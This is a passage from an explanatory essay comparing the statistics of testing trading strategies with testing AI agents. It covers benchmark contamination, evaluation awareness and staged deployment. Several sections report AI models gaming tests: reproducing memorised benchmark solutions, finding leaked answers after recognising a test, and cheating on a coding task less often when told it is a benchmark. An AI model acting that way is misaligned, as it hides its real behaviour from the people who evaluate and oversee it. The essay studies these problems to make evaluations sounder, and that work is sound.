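| One strategy | 1 | 64 | 129 |
| 60 strategies, correlation 0.09 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 13.6 |
| 97 strategies, correlation 0.033 | 23.3 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Any number, correlation 0.033 | at most 30.3 | at least 2.1 | at least 4.3 |

The last row follows because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation. Adding a thousand anomalies to the 97 would save less than eight months.

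The pooled figures assume that all the strategies are equally volatile and that their correlations stay the same when conditions change. They also treat the original Sharpe ratios as known, but estimating them from 27 years of returns on all 97 strategies only raises the 2.8 years to about 3.1.

A pooled test can detect that the average strategy has weakened, but it can't show an investor which ones to drop. The average Sharpe ratio would be 0.25 whether every strategy had lost half of its ratio or half the strategies had lost all of theirs and the rest had lost nothing.

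Confirming that a strategy works at all is somewhat easier than detecting a partial decline, but it can still take years. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years to reach a t-statistic of 2. In one of his tests, a trend-following strategy, which bought assets that had recently risen, gained 55% over the nine years from 2017 to 2025, but its t-statistic was only about 1.5. A portfolio with random weights gained 23% over the same period, so an out-of-sample profit alone is not convincing evidence. Firms that make thousands of trades a day can collect enough evidence in months if the trades are independent.

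### Counting regimes instead of episodes

An agent's developers can run thousands of episodes in a day, so noise within one environment is rarely their main problem. They need to know how often the agent will fail when the environment changes. Suppose it fails in a share *p* of all regimes. The chance that it passes in *n* independently chosen regimes is:

probability of no failures = (1 − p)^n

The 95% upper limit on *p*, the chance of failure in a new regime, is the value at which the probability of seeing no failures is 5%. After ten regimes without a failure, the limit is 26%. The developers need 59 regimes without a failure to bring it below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. If one regime produces a failure, they need 93 regimes instead of 59 to bring the limit below 5%.

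The likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. An agent that never fails is about 18 times as likely to pass in all ten regimes as one that fails in a quarter of regimes, but only 1.7 times as likely as one that fails in one regime out of twenty.

Running more episodes in the same regimes does not make the test much more convincing. Suppose the delivery robot completes 1,000 deliveries in each of ten buildings without a mistake. If the 10,000 deliveries were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.03%. But if a building's layout and paint determine whether the robot finds the right door, it has passed only ten independent tests, and the limit for new buildings is still 26%.

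Real cases fall somewhere in between. The formula for equivalent portfolios also gives a rough answer for these cases if the correlation measures how alike two deliveries in the same building are. At a correlation of 0.5, each building counts as at most two independent tests, however many parcels the robot delivers there. Ten buildings would then count as 20 tests, for a limit of about 14%.

Market data have the same problem. Ten years of daily prices contain about 2,500 observations, but if the market rose for most of that time, they amount to a single test of the strategy in a rising market and don't show how it does in a crash.

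These limits hold only if the tested regimes are a random sample of those where people will use the agent. Developers tend to test where access is easy, but results from fifty-nine office buildings near their headquarters provide very little evidence of how an agent will perform in hospitals.

### Benchmarks that lose their value

A test can also become less informative after people start using it. SWE-bench Verified tests AI models on 500 real programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, changes the code, and passes if the project's tests then succeed. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results.

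OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the benchmark's failure. The first is contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. The problems and their solutions are public, and all the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of them, sometimes word for word. The second is faulty grading. Engineers audited 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82. Many of the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions.

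The two faults push scores in opposite directions, which makes a high score hard to interpret. If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. A model that remembers the original solutions can pass them because it knows the unstated details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning referred to release notes that mentioned the missing detail. A model relying on skill is much less likely to pass such a problem than one that remembers the solution, so a pass has a likelihood ratio well below 1 for skill over contamination.

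The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. That doesn't prove contamination caused the rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems. OpenAI's method for finding contamination also can't measure its effect on scores. Another model, which had the solutions, prompted the tested model for up to 15 turns to draw out what it remembered.

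Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", after an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems contained errors. Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations, also reports that models scored significantly higher after it upgraded their tools and working limits in February 2026. A score therefore partly measures the software around the model, and scores from before and after such an upgrade can show an improvement even when the models are no better.

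Even when a model passes without contamination, its work may not be what a user wants. METR (2026), another organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review changes that had passed the automated grader, and they found many not good enough to accept. The tests are a proxy for useful work, so a model optimised to pass them can get better at passing without becoming more useful.

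Answers can also leak during a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to a benchmark of difficult web searches had spread to papers, blogs and code sites, where a model could find them during the test. In some cases the model worked out which test it was taking and used that knowledge to get the answers.

Publication harms a benchmark much as it harms an anomaly, since both depend on other people not acting on the information. New, unpublished problems restore a benchmark's value for a while. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It also argued for more privately written tests. But outsiders can't easily check the quality of private problems, and faulty grading was one of the two problems with SWE-bench Verified.

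### Models that recognise a test

A stock strategy behaves the same way in a backtest as in live trading, because the same formula runs in both. Language models, however, can often recognise that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. A post by OpenAI reports that this ability has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

In the worst case, a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, it is as likely to behave well in them as a model that behaves well everywhere, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, came close to this conclusion about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, Apollo said the model was so often aware of being tested that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

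Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't establish how often it is aware of being tested. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware, or that its awareness might be harder to see. Anthropic also looks for signs of awareness inside its models, and found signs connected to an actual choice in 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures don't show whether the awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much.

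The direct way to find out whether a model's beliefs about a test affect its behaviour is to change those beliefs and keep everything else the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment that gave two Anthropic models a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a sentence saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had a much smaller drop, from 57% to 53%.

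These rates show how much awareness can weaken the evidence. Suppose a sound model would cheat on this task 2% of the time, and the alternative is a model that cheats at Fable 5.2's rates. Twenty clean attempts favour the sound model by a likelihood ratio of about 2,700 without the extra sentence, but less than 3 with it.

Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model perform better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure improved its results substantially, while giving it a false purpose made them worse.

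The two experiments are easier to reconcile than they seem, because peralice's sentence also revealed part of the objective. Whether or not that explains the difference, nobody can correct a test score by assuming that awareness always raises it.

Another approach is to make the test look like ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders then searched the replies for misbehaviour. The new model suspected it was being tested about as often as models do in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. But old conversations only reflect how people already use the product, so they can't show how the model will behave when people start using it for something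 new.

### A protocol for one agent

Suppose the developers of the delivery robot want to show that it goes to the door whose number is on the parcel. In every training building, that door was also red, to the left of the entrance, and closer than any other.

Before running the test, researchers should write down the rival explanations and what each one predicts. A method such as Brown and Young's may help them decide which explanations are likely. If they commit to one prediction, the result needs almost no statistical correction for the number of strategies tried.

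A written prediction can fail. Gencay tested a rule-based system that he had used for real trading, with its rules fixed before the test. It had gained 34% on gold from 2007 to 2016, but over the next nine years it lost 13% while the price of gold more than tripled.

Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for the language model GPT-5.4 and froze the forecasts before looking at data from real use, although they had updated their method after the model's release. Across several releases, a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 comparable cases. Their method got the direction of the change right in 12 of them, compared with seven for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

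The forecasts also failed in ways that nobody could hide afterwards. Overall, they were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. One form of cheating was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 1.7. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that responded differently.

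The developers also need to count every trial, including abandoned versions of the robot and repeated runs of the same test. Fortune (2026) quotes the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy as saying that AI companies can raise scores by re-running evaluations under different conditions. They also point out that OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra omitted the number of questions in one of its internal tests. Readers need that number to judge how precise a score is, because a score of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 questions and 0.3 with 10,000.

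For AI programmers, Gencay suggests a sealed set of tests and a correction for the number of attempts scored on the visible ones.

For trading strategies, he also estimates the probability of overfitting from the search data alone. The method divides the search period into 16 blocks, picks the best strategy on half of them, and checks whether it beats the median strategy on the other half. It repeats this for every way of choosing the halves. In one search, the best strategy fell below the median in 80% of the splits, and it later lost money. In the search with 102 trials, the figure was 1%, but the winner still did poorly on later data. It had consistently ranked near the top, but most of the strategies it was compared with were losing money. Strategies with a low estimated probability of overfitting still need to be tested on held-out data.

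The next step is to vary the robot's possible cues independently of one another. Changing only one cue at a time can miss a robot that follows the majority of them. In each test below, the robot chooses between the correct door and a wrong one:

| Cues that point to the wrong door | Robot that reads the number | Robot that follows red | Robot that follows most cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | Correct | Correct |
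| Red | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| Left | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Red and left | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Left and closest | Correct | Correct | Wrong |

The simplest remedy is to toss a coin for each cue in each test building. The three cues then appear in all eight combinations, and any robot that relies on the cues will fail in some of those combinations.

The developers should record which door the robot chooses as well as whether it is the correct one. With randomised cues, a robot that always goes to the red door and one that picks a door at random both succeed half the time, but ten visits to the red door in a row are about a thousand times as likely from the first robot. In a real example, the models of Mishra and colleagues that always answered A scored no better than guessing, but a model that guesses evenly among the options would choose A ten times in a row only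 about once in a million tries.

Live use should then grow in stages. After *n* buildings without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so the expected number of failures in the next *n* buildings is at most about three. The developers can therefore double the total number of buildings at each stage, from 10 to 20 to 40, without raising that limit. If three failures would be too many, they need smaller stages or stricter limits on what the robot may do.

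For a trading strategy, the same procedure also measures how far the strategy's own trades move prices, because the amount invested grows at each stage.

After a failure, developers should pause use of the system and turn the failure into a new test. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, then used the incidents to design harder evaluations. It found that improving the model's results on these evaluations also made the model safer in real use. It advises that tests match real tasks in length as well as content, since a series of individually acceptable actions can still lead to a bad outcome. Retraining also changes the policy, so the good results a robot earned before it was corrected don't automatically apply afterward.

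### Regimes that nobody has tested

No finite set of tests can cover every future regime. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges of its own results that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The language model that refused questions from future years is one example.

But a test can be informative about a regime without covering it. A developer who suspected that the model would refuse questions from later years could have checked immediately by putting a later year on a question. A robot that finds the right door under all eight combinations of cues will probably find it in a building with green doors, because the tests have already ruled out the explanations that predict failure there. Tests support claims about new regimes by ruling out rival explanations, which takes far fewer tests than there are regimes.

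The objection is still a problem when the true explanation is one that nobody has thought of. Suppose that before testing, the developers give a 60% chance that the robot is sound, 30% that it follows one of the named cues, and 10% that it has some other fault that these tests would never reveal. A set of results with a ratio of 1,000 against the named cues raises the chance that the robot is sound to:

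0.6 / (0.6 + 0.0003 + 0.1) = 86%

Even a perfect record on the same tests can't raise it any further, because a robot with the hidden fault would pass them too. To do better, the developers have to think of new rival explanations, and people who did not build the robot may be better at this. The 10% is a guess, and someone who guessed 30% instead would never get above 67%.

The developers can also limit the damage from a fault they did not foresee. An investor can put only a small share of a portfolio into any one strategy, which is sensible when it can take decades to detect that a strategy has stopped working. A robot's mistakes are usually visible within hours, so its developers can let it make some and correct them. Under those conditions, an 86% chance of soundness may be enough for delivering parcels, but it is not enough for an agent whose first mistake could be irreversible.
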